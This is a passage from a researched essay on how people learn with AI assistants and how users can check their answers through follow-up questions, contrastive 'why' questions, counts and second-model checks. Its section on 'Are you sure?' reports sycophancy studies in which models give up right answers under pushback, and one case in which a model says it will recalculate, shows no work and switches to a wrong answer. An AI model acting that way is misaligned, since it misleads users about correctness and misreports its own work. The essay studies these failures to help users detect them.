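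The steering trials also changed more than the questions people asked. Bastani and colleagues withheld answers and added teacher-designed hints, so either change could have prevented the loss. Taking notes might help even students who never use AI. Franco and colleagues' guidance led students to paste fewer questions into ChatGPT but didn't raise their exam scores, so changing how people use an assistant doesn't guarantee that they learn more.

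Making people do more of the thinking can also backfire. Fan describes a semester-long trial in which Alsaiari and colleagues gave 329 students different kinds of AI feedback. Students who were told what to improve had about three times the odds of revising their work as those who got only questions to reflect on. Beginners often didn't know what to do with such questions. This result is about revision rather than later ability, but a student who can't act on a hint is unlikely to learn much from it.

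### A trial that could settle the question

Fan proposes linking records of how people use AI, with their consent, to later tests without it. The researchers would also vary whether the assistant gives answers, hints, feedback or an evaluation of the person's own attempt. To separate the effect of explanations from the kind of person who asks for them, they could add a question about what people want before assigning the help:

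1. Everyone takes a pretest that is hard enough to distinguish good from very good. They also say whether they would rather have answers or explanations.
2. Whatever they said, the researchers randomly assign them to one of four groups: answers only, answers with explanations, explanations plus a requirement to write down the key step before moving on, or no AI.
3. All four groups study for the same length of time and know that they will earn more for a good score on the final test.
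4. A week later, everyone solves familiar and unfamiliar problems without AI.

The most informative results would come from people who wanted answers rather than explanations. If they learned more when they got explanations anyway, explanations help even people who wouldn't have asked for them. If explanations made no difference to them, but people who had wanted explanations did well in every group, the earlier patterns mostly reflected differences between the people asking. The group that has to write down the key step would show whether readers have to do some work for an explanation to be useful. People in this group could still copy the step without thinking, but the researchers could read what they wrote.

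Such a trial would have to be large. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 SD at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² ≈ 392

A study with four groups would need about 1,570 people who preferred answers. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, 61% of participants mainly asked for answers. At that rate, the researchers would have to recruit about 2,600 people. Lira and colleagues had 2,997 participants in their comparison of AI with professional editors.

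## What follow-up conversation adds

Everyone in a group in such a trial would get much the same explanation, although each person might be stuck at a different point. In a conversation, people can say where they are stuck. A user who asks "why isn't it 90%, if the test catches 90% of cases?" has probably mixed up the share of ill people who test positive with the share of people testing positive who are ill. The assistant can then explain that one point instead of repeating the whole count.

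Users can also ask for a simpler or more technical version, and they can compare replies. Suppose an assistant says that 90% of people who test positive are ill but, when the user asks for a count, says that nine out of 98 are. The user can tell that at least one reply is wrong, even without knowing which.

Conversations that explain things contain three kinds of exchange.

| Exchange | Example | What it can bring out |
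|---|---|---|
| The user asks for clarification | "Why do the healthy people matter?" | A step the user is missing |
| The assistant asks what the user means | "Do you have symptoms, or was this routine screening?" | That 1% is the wrong starting figure for this patient |
| The assistant tests the user | "What if 10% of people had the disease?" | Whether the user can apply the reasoning to a new case |

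Users can only ask about gaps they have noticed. Someone who wrongly believes they understand the count has no reason to ask, so a question from the assistant may be the only way to find the mistake.

### Asking a loan system for its reasons

He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, tested whether conversation helps people understand an AI system (XAI is short for "explainable AI"). Their 306 participants judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. For each applicant, people made a decision alone, saw the AI's prediction and then made a final decision. The AI was right 70% of the time. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of five conditions:

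- The prediction alone.
- A dashboard with five kinds of explanation of the prediction, such as how much each fact about the applicant had counted.
- A menu chat, which gave the same explanations when people picked questions from a list.
- A menu chat that also compared the AI's reasons with the three facts the person had considered most important.
- A chat in which people could type any question, and GPT-4 replied using the same explanations.

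| Condition | Average time | Agreed with the AI | Switched when the AI was right and they were wrong | Kept their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 22 min | 74% | 35% | 57% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 34 min | 86% | 50% | 29% | 65% |
| Menu chat | 52 min | 89% | 60% | 23% | 67% |
| Menu chat with comparison | 45 min | 85% | 52% | 26% | 64% |
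| GPT-4 chat | 62 min | 89% | 48% | 11% | 63% |

All four kinds of explanation increased overreliance, or accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong. The GPT-4 chat increased it most: people who used it gave up 89% of their right answers when the AI disagreed, compared with 43% for people who saw only the AI's prediction. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, and all of them did worse than the AI alone.

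To measure understanding, the researchers asked people which three facts had mattered most to their decisions, and compared these with the facts that had mattered most to the AI. The match was significantly worse with the GPT-4 chat than with the dashboard or either menu chat. The measure is imperfect because someone could know what the AI relied on and still consider other facts more important. But people in the GPT-4 group agreed with the AI 89% of the time, so they often accepted its conclusions without sharing its reasons.

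People with the dashboard or a menu chat rated the AI as more understandable and predictable than people who saw only the prediction. The other two measures of trust didn't differ significantly. The menu chats also didn't significantly improve trust or self-rated understanding compared with the dashboard, although He and colleagues write in their abstract that conversation can improve both.

The exact figures for overreliance are uncertain because the AI was wrong about only three of the ten applicants, so each person had at most three chances to keep a right answer. The GPT-4 chat was also a follow-up that wasn't in the researchers' original plan, and newer models might explain the predictions better.

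Fluent replies may be part of the problem. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, Feustel, Rach and colleagues showed 20 raters questions that people had asked about loan and diabetes predictions. Each question came with a fixed template reply and one from an OpenAI model. Laypeople rated the model's replies as more factually accurate than the templates, while experts rated them as less accurate. The raters barely agreed about accuracy, so these ratings don't establish which replies were better. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, even the three most consistent raters in each group scored below 0.04. Checking the replies for accuracy was evidently hard, even for experts who had the facts in front of them.

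### Tutoring through questions

The participants in the loan study asked most of the questions, but in tutoring, the tutor asks many of them. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports a UK trial of LearnLM that also compared tutoring with a fixed text. After a mistake, each of the 165 pupils got either a written hint about that mistake or a chat with a tutor. In some chats, the tutor checked and sent messages that LearnLM had drafted.

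| Help after a mistake | Got the same question right on the next try | Got the first question on the next topic right |
|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Chat with a human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| Chat with LearnLM, checked by a tutor | 93.0% | 66.2% |

Conversation had a large advantage when pupils tried the same question again, but it may have led some of them most of the way to the answer. On the next topic, which is a better test of understanding, the advantage was only about 5 to 10 percentage points. The difference between LearnLM and the human tutors could be due to chance.

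The platform also told LearnLM which misconception lay behind each wrong answer, which an ordinary assistant would have to work out from the conversation. The tutors sent about three quarters of LearnLM's messages unchanged. When they made changes, it was most often to adjust the pace, because LearnLM kept asking questions after pupils had lost patience. One tutor described it asking pupils to explain answers they had already got right and understood.

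The main assistants now have modes for learning. *Towards AI Agents for Course Instruction in Higher Education* (2025) describes how ChatGPT's study mode asks questions and gives hints instead of immediately showing the full answer, while Gemini's Guided Learning explains concepts gradually and checks understanding along the way. Study mode is ChatGPT with special instructions, which OpenAI wrote with teachers and other experts.

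OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) gives early results from a randomized study of more than 300 college students preparing for exams. In microeconomics, students with access to study mode scored about 15% higher than students who used websites such as Google Search and YouTube but no AI. In neuroscience, where technical problems cut into study time, there was no clear difference. The study didn't include a group with ordinary ChatGPT, so it can't show whether study mode's questions and hints helped or whether any access to the model would have helped as much.

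A much larger trial tested tools that instructors designed for their own classes. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, studied 7,200 students, mainly in applied maths, science and technology courses. They randomly chose which classes got the tools immediately and which waited a term. The tools raised scores in exams taken without AI by 0.32 standard deviations (margin of error 0.06 to 0.59).

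Most instructors required students to attempt problems and explain their reasoning before seeing answers, so this is some evidence that an assistant can help by testing its users. But the tools also included simulations, role-play and extra practice, and the trial couldn't separate the effects of these features. One instructor also changed the assistant's instructions several times, but it kept answering the discussion questions for the students.

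### Judging what people find hard

An assistant has to judge what its user will find difficult before it can choose a good question or the right level of detail. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked more than 20 models to estimate the difficulty of questions from the US medical licensing exam, a Cambridge English reading test and the SAT, a US college admission test. The models also saw the correct answers. The researchers compared the estimates with difficulty ratings based on real students' results, using a correlation that is 1 if the two rankings match and 0 if they are unrelated.

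The average correlation was only 0.28. It was 0.34 for GPT-5, lower than the 0.44 for the older GPT-4.1. On the medical questions, the average was 0.13. The more advanced models' estimates also bunched together and made the questions look easier than they were.

One likely reason is that the models rarely struggle with the same questions as people. Over 90% of the models could solve 70% of the medical questions that students found hardest. Telling a model to act like a weak student usually changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point. Averaging each model's estimates across several imagined student levels worked better and raised GPT-5's correlation to 0.47, probably because it smoothed out random errors.

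These models had to make their estimates without any input from students. In a conversation, an assistant can ask what the user already knows. *TeachLM* (October 2025) reported an informal test of the learning modes from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, on topics from quadratic equations to black holes. All three spent almost no time finding out the learner's level, goal or motivation. They may have improved since then, but a user who wants an explanation at the right level would be wise to volunteer this information.

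The same applies to questions about what the user means. A patient with symptoms should mention them, because the assistant may not ask. Clarifying the count also won't show that its starting figure is wrong.

### When a user asks "Are you sure?"

A user can also challenge an answer. If the assistant then changes its answer, it may have found a mistake, or it may just be deferring to the user. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy.

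In the simplest experiment, a model answers a question, the user writes "Are you sure?" and the model answers again. Laban and colleagues tried this with ten models in 2023, and the models changed 46% of their answers, according to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026). In a 2025 test called SycEval, Fanous and colleagues challenged models' answers about maths and medicine. The challenges had four levels of strength, from a plain contradiction to a made-up citation, according to *FIGS* (2026). *PARROT* (2025) gives the overall rate of sycophancy as about 58%, but most of the changes counted were from wrong answers to right ones, so the rate includes many useful corrections.

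The result also depends on whether the user suggests another answer. In tests on three small open-weight models, Gupta and colleagues found that adding "I think the answer is [X]" to a challenge raised the share of replies that matched the suggestion by 14 to 50 percentage points.

*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested eleven more capable models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Because models sometimes change their answers without any pressure, it compared each challenge with an otherwise identical conversation in which the user only asked for the answer again. On questions about whether an action was wrong, the models that gave way most to an opposing opinion were different from those that gave way most to a plain challenge. A fairly confident opposing opinion made GPT-5 mini change its verdict 38 percentage points more often, while a mild challenge added only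 5. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 13 and 22. So a model that keeps its verdict on an action when a user asks "are you sure?" may still change it when the user says "I think it's wrong".

Moral questions often have no agreed answer, so the researchers also gave six models arithmetic problems. The models had to follow a short program through many rounds and say whether a number ended up above a threshold. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers far more often than right ones when the user pushed back. It showed new calculations in 15% of its replies when the user just asked again, but in 70% to 91% in response to most of the polite challenges. Haiku 4.5 usually changed its answer without showing any work. When the user stated an opposing opinion, it gave up right answers more often than wrong ones.

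Most of these models did little or no reasoning before replying, but reasoning doesn't always prevent a model from giving way. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) reports that when models with strong reasoning gave way, the most common pattern was that the reasoning trace stayed correct while the stated answer became wrong. Users who can't see the trace would get the wrong answer without the correct reasoning. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) found that larger models gave way less than smaller ones from the same family, which is some evidence that better models resist more.

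Models can also be too reluctant to change their answers. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked Google's small Gemma 3 12B model to choose between two latitudes for a city, then let it reconsider, sometimes with advice supposedly from another model. It changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the researchers hid its first answer, but only 13.1% when they showed it. With its answer visible and no advice, it never changed. Yet when the advice contradicted its answer, it lost more confidence than the adviser's stated accuracy justified. The same model can therefore stick to an answer when a user merely asks again and give it up too easily when the user disagrees.

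### What a changed or unchanged answer tells the user

How much a changed answer reveals depends on how often the model abandons wrong answers and how often it abandons right ones. In one arithmetic test, Huang and Zhang gave Sonnet 4.6 a full written solution as if it were the model's own earlier answer, then disputed it. After one challenge, the model corrected 57% of the wrong solutions and abandoned 6% of the right ones. If a model behaved like this on 1,000 answers, 900 of them right, it would correct 57 wrong answers and abandon 54 right ones.

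| | Changed | Unchanged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong at first | 57 | 43 | 100 |
| Right at first | 54 | 846 | 900 |
| Total | 111 | 889 | 1,000 |

As in the disease test, a large share of the positive results are false alarms, and only about half of the changed answers were wrong to begin with. About 95% of the unchanged answers are right, compared with 90% of all answers before the challenge.

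These rates come from one model and one kind of problem, and a change of answer from many other models would be less informative. If a model abandoned right and wrong answers equally often, the user would learn nothing from a change. The original answer would still have a 90% chance of being right, so the user would be worse off accepting the new one.

A changed answer is more credible when the reply shows new calculations. Under most of the polite challenges, 85% to 94% of Sonnet 4.6's replies with new calculations ended with the right answer. But a model may claim to have recalculated without doing so. In one example, Haiku 4.5 had followed a program through 54 rounds and got the right answer. After the user disagreed, it said it would recalculate, showed no calculations and switched to the wrong answer. A user who has suggested an answer also has little reason to treat the model's agreement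 as a second opinion.

A model may repeat an answer only because it has nothing to correct it with. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) tested 81 trivia questions that Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, had answered wrongly twice. Asking again, up to a fifth turn, corrected two answers, and starting a new chat corrected none. Telling the model the right answer corrected 75% to 95%, but a user who knew the answer wouldn't have needed to ask. Larger models may find more of their own mistakes, especially in arithmetic, where they can redo the steps. For facts like these, outside evidence worked far better than asking again. Retrieved sentences that contained the right answer corrected 67% to 76% of such persistent errors, while those that didn't corrected at most 12%.

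## Questions that let a user check or rebuild the reasoning

Asking "are you sure?" again rarely corrects a model that keeps repeating a wrong answer, but asking a different question may show the user that the answer is wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve people's decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer.

### When people check an answer

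Fok and Weld reviewed 29 results from experiments in which an AI advised people on a decision. They looked for cases where people given the AI's explanations did better than either the people or the AI alone. Explanations clearly achieved this in only five cases, and Fok and Weld judged that in all five, people could use the explanation to verify the answer. In three more, people and AI together did better, but the AI's prediction and confidence score worked just as well without an explanation. Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves and already knew the studies' results, so the link between verifiable explanations and better decisions may be weaker than it looks.

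Their clearest example is a maze. If an AI says that a maze has a way out and highlights the route, anyone can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. This is much quicker than searching a large maze for a route, and it works however the AI found the route. But a line that crosses a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no way out, because there may be another route.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* with mazes that had four possible exits, only one of them correct. A simulated AI picked the correct exit about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, its route went through a wall.

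- In small and medium-sized mazes, highlighting the route made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In large mazes, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong exits.
- When the AI gave the route in words ("left, up, right, up"), people accepted wrong exits about as often as when they saw no route.
- When the line turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong exit, though only 15 people saw this version.
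- People accepted fewer wrong exits when each right answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

The highlighted line and the list of turns describe the same route, so the difference very probably comes from the effort of checking. This fits the earlier rule that a check is worthwhile when p × d × L is greater than c, the effort it takes. A user can lower c by asking for a reply that is easier to check. Mazes are a favourable case, though, because everyone can recognise a wall. Someone who can't tell whether a law applies to their situation won't gain much from a quick pointer to it.

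### What makes a question useful

These results suggest two conditions for a good question:

1. The user can judge the reply without trusting the model.
2. If the answer is wrong, it is hard to give a reply that looks right.

"How confident are you?" fails the first condition because the user has to trust the model's reply. "Can you explain that more simply?" may help a confused reader, but it fails the second condition because a wrong answer can also have a simple explanation. Asking the model to work through the disease test in counts meets both conditions, because the user can redo the sums and no correct set of counts leads to the wrong answer of 90%.

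Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, have a stricter version of the second condition. They count a check as evidence only if a false claim has a known chance of failing it, however the model replies. Suppose an assistant says that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists everything that would have to be true, such as that a speaker's two sessions don't overlap. They pick one requirement at random, ask the assistant for the relevant entries and compare these with the original records. If there are J requirements and the schedule has a conflict, the chance that it passes n such checks is at most

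(1 − 1/J)ⁿ

With 100 requirements, the organiser would need 299 passed checks to get this below 5%, so it would be quicker to check the whole list once. Random checks work much better when a single mistake would show up in many of them. For example, suppose an assistant multiplies two large tables of numbers (matrices), A and B, and says the result is C. The user can choose a random column r of zeros and ones and compare A(Br) with Cr, which takes far less arithmetic than multiplying A by B. If C is wrong anywhere, the two results differ at least half the time, so a wrong C has at most about a 3% chance of passing five checks.

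Most questions to an assistant don't come with known chances, but the reasoning still applies roughly. Let a be the share of answers that are right, s the chance that a right answer gets a satisfactory reply, and w the chance that a wrong answer does. By Bayes's rule, after a satisfactory reply,

P(answer is right) = as / (as + (1 − a)w)

If 90% of answers are right, and a follow-up question gets a satisfactory reply for 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, a satisfactory reply raises the chance that the answer is right to about 98%. If wrong answers also get satisfactory replies 95% of the time, the chance stays at 90%.

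Zhang and colleagues haven't yet tested their method with people. But in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) found some support for the idea that a useful reply has to add something. They tried several ways of changing a model's explanations to help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Rewriting the explanations in another style or adding a well-calibrated statement of confidence didn't help. Comparing a maths solution with alternatives and pointing out inconsistencies did help, as did adding outside fact-checks to factual answers. The readers in these tests were language models. In a study with 19 students, people judged 83.6% of maths answers correctly without an explanation and 80.9% with one.

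Zhu and colleagues also found that errors by more accurate models tended to be harder to spot from the models' explanations. As assistants improve, users may therefore catch a smaller share of mistakes just by reading carefully, and questions that produce new evidence may become more important.

### Questions for checking an answer

A user can start by asking what the answer depends on. Suppose an assistant says that £10,000 invested today will be worth about £76,000 in 30 years. When asked, it should explain that it assumed growth of 7% a year. The user can compare that rate with past returns, or redo the sum with 4%, which gives only about £32,000. A long answer often depends mainly on one or two assumptions like this, which the user may be able to judge without following the rest.

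Asking an AI for its assumptions fails when the reply leaves out the one that is wrong. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, the mathematician Najib Idrissi (2026) worries about AI-written proofs in which an extra assumption slips in, or a theorem is used where it doesn't apply, surrounded by a lot of sensible mathematics. Finding such a mistake takes expertise. There seem to be no trials of whether asking for assumptions helps ordinary users find errors.

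Asking which sentence in a source supports a factual claim helps users check it. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, an AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted biography that says so, which settles the question. In another, the AI says that a film review is positive and highlights praise for the special effects, but the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. A quotation can therefore settle what a source says on a specific point, but checking an overall judgement requires reading the whole text.

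People in Kim and colleagues' experiment accepted fewer wrong answers when they had sources, but the physicians who used CORA often accepted wrong answers that a source seemed to support. A reference may also not exist, and it is better to look it up in a catalogue than to ask a model whether it is real. *HALLMARK* (2026) reports that checking references with language models costs about a hundred times as much as with simple lookup tools, and that the models raise enough false alarms to need human review.

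When an answer is a formula or a general method, the user can ask what it gives in the smallest case. Suppose an assistant says that when n people all shake hands with each other, there are n²/2 handshakes. For two people, that makes two handshakes, but there is only one. A user can find this mistake without being able to derive the right formula, n(n − 1)/2.

A wrong rule can also get many small cases right. The formula n² − n + 41 gives a prime number for every n from 1 to 40, but for n = 41 it gives 41 × 41. Trying small cases is routine in mathematics, but there seems to be no experiment on whether it helps people catch an assistant's errors.

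Users can also ask what would count as a counterexample. One exception is enough to refute a general claim, and recognising an exception is usually much easier than proving there are none. If an assistant writes a spreadsheet formula meant to work for any date, the user can ask which dates are most likely to break it. The assistant might suggest 29 February, and the user can test that date in the spreadsheet instead of trusting the assistant. But if the assistant can't think of an exception, that proves little. Idrissi asks models for counterexamples when doing research, but whether this helps people without such expertise is untested.

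Asking for the best case against an answer is similar, but it works for questions where no single exception would settle them. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who saw arguments on both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers, perhaps partly because they became more doubtful in general. A model can produce objections to anything, so the user should ask which specific step or fact a critic would dispute and how to check it. For example, the user can look up whether "the tax threshold changed in April", whereas "the figures may be out of date" applies to almost every answer.

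### Why this answer rather than another

When a reporter asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, he supposedly replied, "Because that's where the money is." The reporter wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than living honestly, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than other places. Philosophers use this story to show that a why-question usually contains a hidden comparison, because the person asking wants to know why one thing happened rather than another.

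The philosopher Peter Lipton proposed that an explanation of why P happened rather than Q should cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case of Q. *Contrastive Explanation* (Miller, 2018) adopts this rule for AI. Miller's example is a program that identifies a bird in a picture as a crow. The bird's beak and feathers are reasons to call it a crow, but a magpie has them too. Someone who asks "why a crow rather than a magpie?" needs to hear about a difference, such as the magpie's white colouring.

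This makes the reply shorter and often easier to check. The user only has to look for white feathers. If the bird is really a magpie, any difference the reply cites in the crow's favour must be false or irrelevant. Fok and Weld make a related suggestion about mazes. If an AI says which of three exits is nearest and highlights the route to it, the user still can't tell whether another exit is nearer. Fok and Weld expect that showing the shortest routes to all three would solve this, but they didn't test it.

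A "why" question works best when it names the alternative the user has in mind, because the assistant may otherwise guess a different one. Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, gave people and models 15 short stories, each followed by a question such as "Why did Sally open the window?" This could mean "Why did she open the window rather than turn on the air conditioning?", among other things. GPT-5.2's most common interpretation matched people's in 10 of the 15 cases, while an older model, Llama-3.1-70B, matched in 12.

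Contrastive questions have more evidence than the other questions so far, though most of it concerns learning. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) asked 628 people to choose the best of seven kinds of exercise for fictional characters with different goals and abilities. For 14 characters, most people had help from a simulated AI, which chose correctly for ten of them. One-sided explanations gave reasons for the AI's choice, while contrastive ones compared it with another exercise, for example by explaining that running helps with weight loss because it is a cardio exercise and pilates isn't. Everyone then chose exercises for five more characters without help.

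| Help during practice | Right choices afterwards, alone | Wrong AI suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | – |
| One-sided explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Comparison with the choice most people would make | 47% | 58% |
| Comparison with a random choice | 41% | 54% |
| Comparison with the person's own first choice | 43% | 59% |

People learned significantly more when the AI compared its choice with a likely human one than when they got a one-sided explanation. The other two comparisons were not clearly better than a one-sided explanation. None of the comparisons made people significantly less likely to accept the AI's wrong suggestions.

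One reason may be that when the AI was wrong, the explanation usually compared its choice with an even worse one. When people had chosen first, the AI explained why its suggestion was better than theirs, even when it wasn't, and Buçinca and colleagues think this was persuasive. A contrastive explanation therefore protects users only if they can check the difference it describes, and the participants probably didn't know enough about exercise to do that. The researchers also tested learning only immediately afterward, so they don't know whether it lasted.

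*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) found that contrastive questions led to much shorter explanations of what an autonomous system had done, with some evidence that people preferred and trusted the shorter explanations more. In some situations, a full explanation was worse than none. Greater trust doesn't show that people were better at checking the explanations, but shorter ones give them less to check.

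### Questions for rebuilding the reasoning

Someone who wants to understand the subject has to do some of the reasoning, so it helps to ask questions that limit how much the assistant reveals. The simplest way is to ask for a hint about only the next step. If a student is stuck on the disease test, the assistant might ask "how many of the 1,000 people are healthy?" and let the student continue from there on their own.

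In Bastani and colleagues' trial, hints prevented a loss but brought no gain over practising alone. Hints fail when a student can't act on them or just keeps asking for more. An ordinary assistant will also probably give the answer unless the user tells it not to.

Users can also predict the answer to a new case before asking the AI about it. A wrong prediction reveals a gap in understanding that they hadn't noticed, as Chromik and colleagues' participants found when they saw their scores. Writing the prediction down is important because it is easy to think "I would have said that" after seeing the answer.

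The evidence that committing to an answer first improves learning is mixed. Buçinca and colleagues' participants who committed first learned more than people without AI, but not significantly more than people who got a one-sided explanation straight away. They also felt less competent and less free to make their own decisions. If the assistant gets the new case wrong, a user with the right idea may abandon it, so starting with a case whose answer is known from another source is safer.

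Finally, users can restate the reasoning in their own words and ask the assistant to criticise it. Trying to explain something often exposes gaps before anyone replies, and the assistant may then identify the step that went wrong. The main danger is that the assistant will politely approve a mistaken version. "Find the first step that is wrong or missing" is probably better than "is this right?", because a reply that names a step gives the user something to check. A user could also include a deliberate mistake. If the assistant misses it, its approval of the rest means little. No trial seems to have isolated the effect of having an assistant criticise a restatement.

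### Working through the disease test

Suppose an assistant says that someone who tests positive has about a 9% chance of being ill, and explains this with Bayes's rule. The user can't follow the formula, so they first ask for the same explanation in counts of people.

The evidence for asking an AI to restate percentages as counts is unusually strong. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) cites a meta-analysis in which an average of 4% of people solved Bayesian reasoning problems stated in percentages and 24% solved them when stated in counts. Among medical students in *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, the figures were 7% and 45%. A diagram that splits people into ill and healthy, then splits each group by test result, can help further. In *Natural frequency trees improve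 diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning*, 6% solved the problems from a text with percentages, 42% from a text with counts, and 60% from a diagram with counts. The typical time for a correct solution fell from about ten minutes with the percentage text to about three with the diagram.

Most people in the meta-analysis failed with counts, though they had to solve the problems themselves, which is harder than following a worked solution. Weber and colleagues found that many people converted the counts back into probabilities, the method they knew from school, and then couldn't solve the problem. So the user should ask the assistant to use whole numbers of people until the final step.

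People may not realise how much the format of a statistic affects their reasoning. In *Improving patient understanding of prenatal screening tests*, almost 30% of people reasoned correctly from counts and almost nobody did from percentages, but people rated the two formats about equally useful. Training an assistant on such ratings would do little to make it favour counts, so it is worth asking for them.

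Next, the user asks which of the three figures matters most. An assistant could name any of them and sound plausible, so the user should ask it to show what happens when each one changes. The table gives the results for 1,000 people.

| Change | Ill and positive | Healthy but positive | Chance of being ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 89 | 9% |
| The test detects every case | 10 | 89 | 10% |
| The false alarm rate halves to 4.5% | 9 | 45 | 17% |
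| Twice as many people have the disease | 18 | 88 | 17% |

Even a test that never missed a case would barely change the answer. The false alarm rate and the number of ill people matter much more, because they determine how far false alarms outnumber true positives. The user can check every row with a calculator.

The user then predicts what happens if 10% of people have the disease, and writes the prediction down before asking. The right answer is about 53%, from 90 true positives and 81 false ones. A wrong prediction can show what the user has misunderstood:

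- Someone who says 9% hasn't seen that the number of ill people matters.
- Someone who says 92% has multiplied the old answer by ten. They know that there are ten times as many true positives, but have forgotten that these also increase the total number of positive results.
- Someone who says 90% has gone back to the detection rate.

For another case, the user can use published figures instead of relying on the assistant's arithmetic. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* (Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel, 2026) describes an example from Germany's public health institute, in which a rapid Covid test detects 80% of infections and wrongly flags 2% of healthy people. If five people in 10,000 are infected, only 2.0% of those who test positive have the virus. If 1,000 are infected, 81.6% do. A user who can calculate both percentages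 from the test's properties and the infection rates understands the method well enough to use it on a new problem.

Suppose the assistant had answered 90%, mistaking the detection rate for the answer. Hefter and colleagues call this the inverse fallacy. The same questions would let the user catch this mistake, which is common. In their study of 30 physicians and 56 students, 65% to 93% of answers to each problem were wrong, and people were often confident in their wrong answers.

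| Question | What the assistant would have to say to defend 90% |
|---|---|
| How many of 1,000 people test positive, and how many of those are ill? | Nine are ill and only one is healthy, although 9% of 990 people is 89 |
| Which figure matters most? | Only the detection rate matters, so the answer would be the same however rare the disease was |
| What if nobody has the disease? | 90% of people who test positive are still ill |
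| Why 90% rather than 9%? | The 89 healthy people who test positive don't count |
| What if 10% of people have the disease? | The answer is still 90% |

The third question needs no arithmetic, because if nobody has the disease, every positive result is a false alarm. An assistant would probably detect the contradiction and correct its answer. This is more useful than getting a different answer by asking "are you sure?", because the user can see why the old answer was wrong.

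None of these questions tests the starting figure of 1%, so the user should also ask whom it refers to and where it comes from.

### Asking other models to find errors

When a model gives Idrissi a promising argument, Idrissi usually asks two or three other models to find what is wrong with it, and then reads the argument critically. The models' objections often save time. But Idrissi doesn't treat their agreement as independent confirmation, because their errors are not independent.

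Agreement among models is worth much less if they tend to miss the same mistakes. Suppose each of three models would miss a certain kind of mistake 20% of the time. If they missed it independently, all three would miss it only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they all missed it in the same cases, perhaps because they had learned from similar text, the figure would still be 20%, and the second and third models would add nothing. The real figure is probably somewhere in between, but a user can't easily tell where. An objection is more useful than agreement because it points to a step that the user can examine, whichever model it came from.

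Zhang and colleagues' simulations show how much the value of such checking can vary. One model answered multiple-choice questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from the harder Humanity's Last Exam. A second model challenged the first, then accepted or rejected its answer. The table shows how often the second model accepted an answer that the first model had never changed.

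| Answering model | Checking model | Questions | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 15% (7 of 47) | 67% (101 of 151) |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA Diamond | 4% (2 of 45) | 54% (83 of 153) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 32% (134 of 417) | 25% (24 of 96) |
| GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 37% (110 of 298) | 73% (158 of 215) |

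On the science questions, the second model's acceptance was good evidence that an answer was right. On the harder exam, Haiku accepted wrong answers at least as often as right ones, so its acceptance was not evidence that an answer was right. It may have lacked the knowledge to challenge the difficult parts. Gemini still distinguished right answers from wrong ones, but it accepted more than a third of the wrong answers. Newer models may do better on these questions, but users are most likely to want a second opinion on questions that are hard for current models.

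Haiku accepted wrong answers less often when Sonnet argued for them on purpose. On the science questions, it accepted 6% of these answers, or 9% when the researchers also told Sonnet that the checker was a smaller model and to keep up a convincing defence.

A user can also give another model the original question without showing it the first answer. If the two answers differ, at least one is wrong, and the user knows where to look. If they agree, the models may still share a mistake. Many people believe that a positive result on the disease test means a 90% chance of illness, so two models that had picked up this belief from human text would give the same wrong answer.

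### When no reply can be checked

Some requests for reasons get answers that give the user almost nothing to verify. If an employer asks an assistant why it recommended one applicant out of ten, it might reply that this person has the strongest leadership experience. The employer can find that experience on the applicant's CV but can't tell from the answer whether the assistant chose the right applicant.

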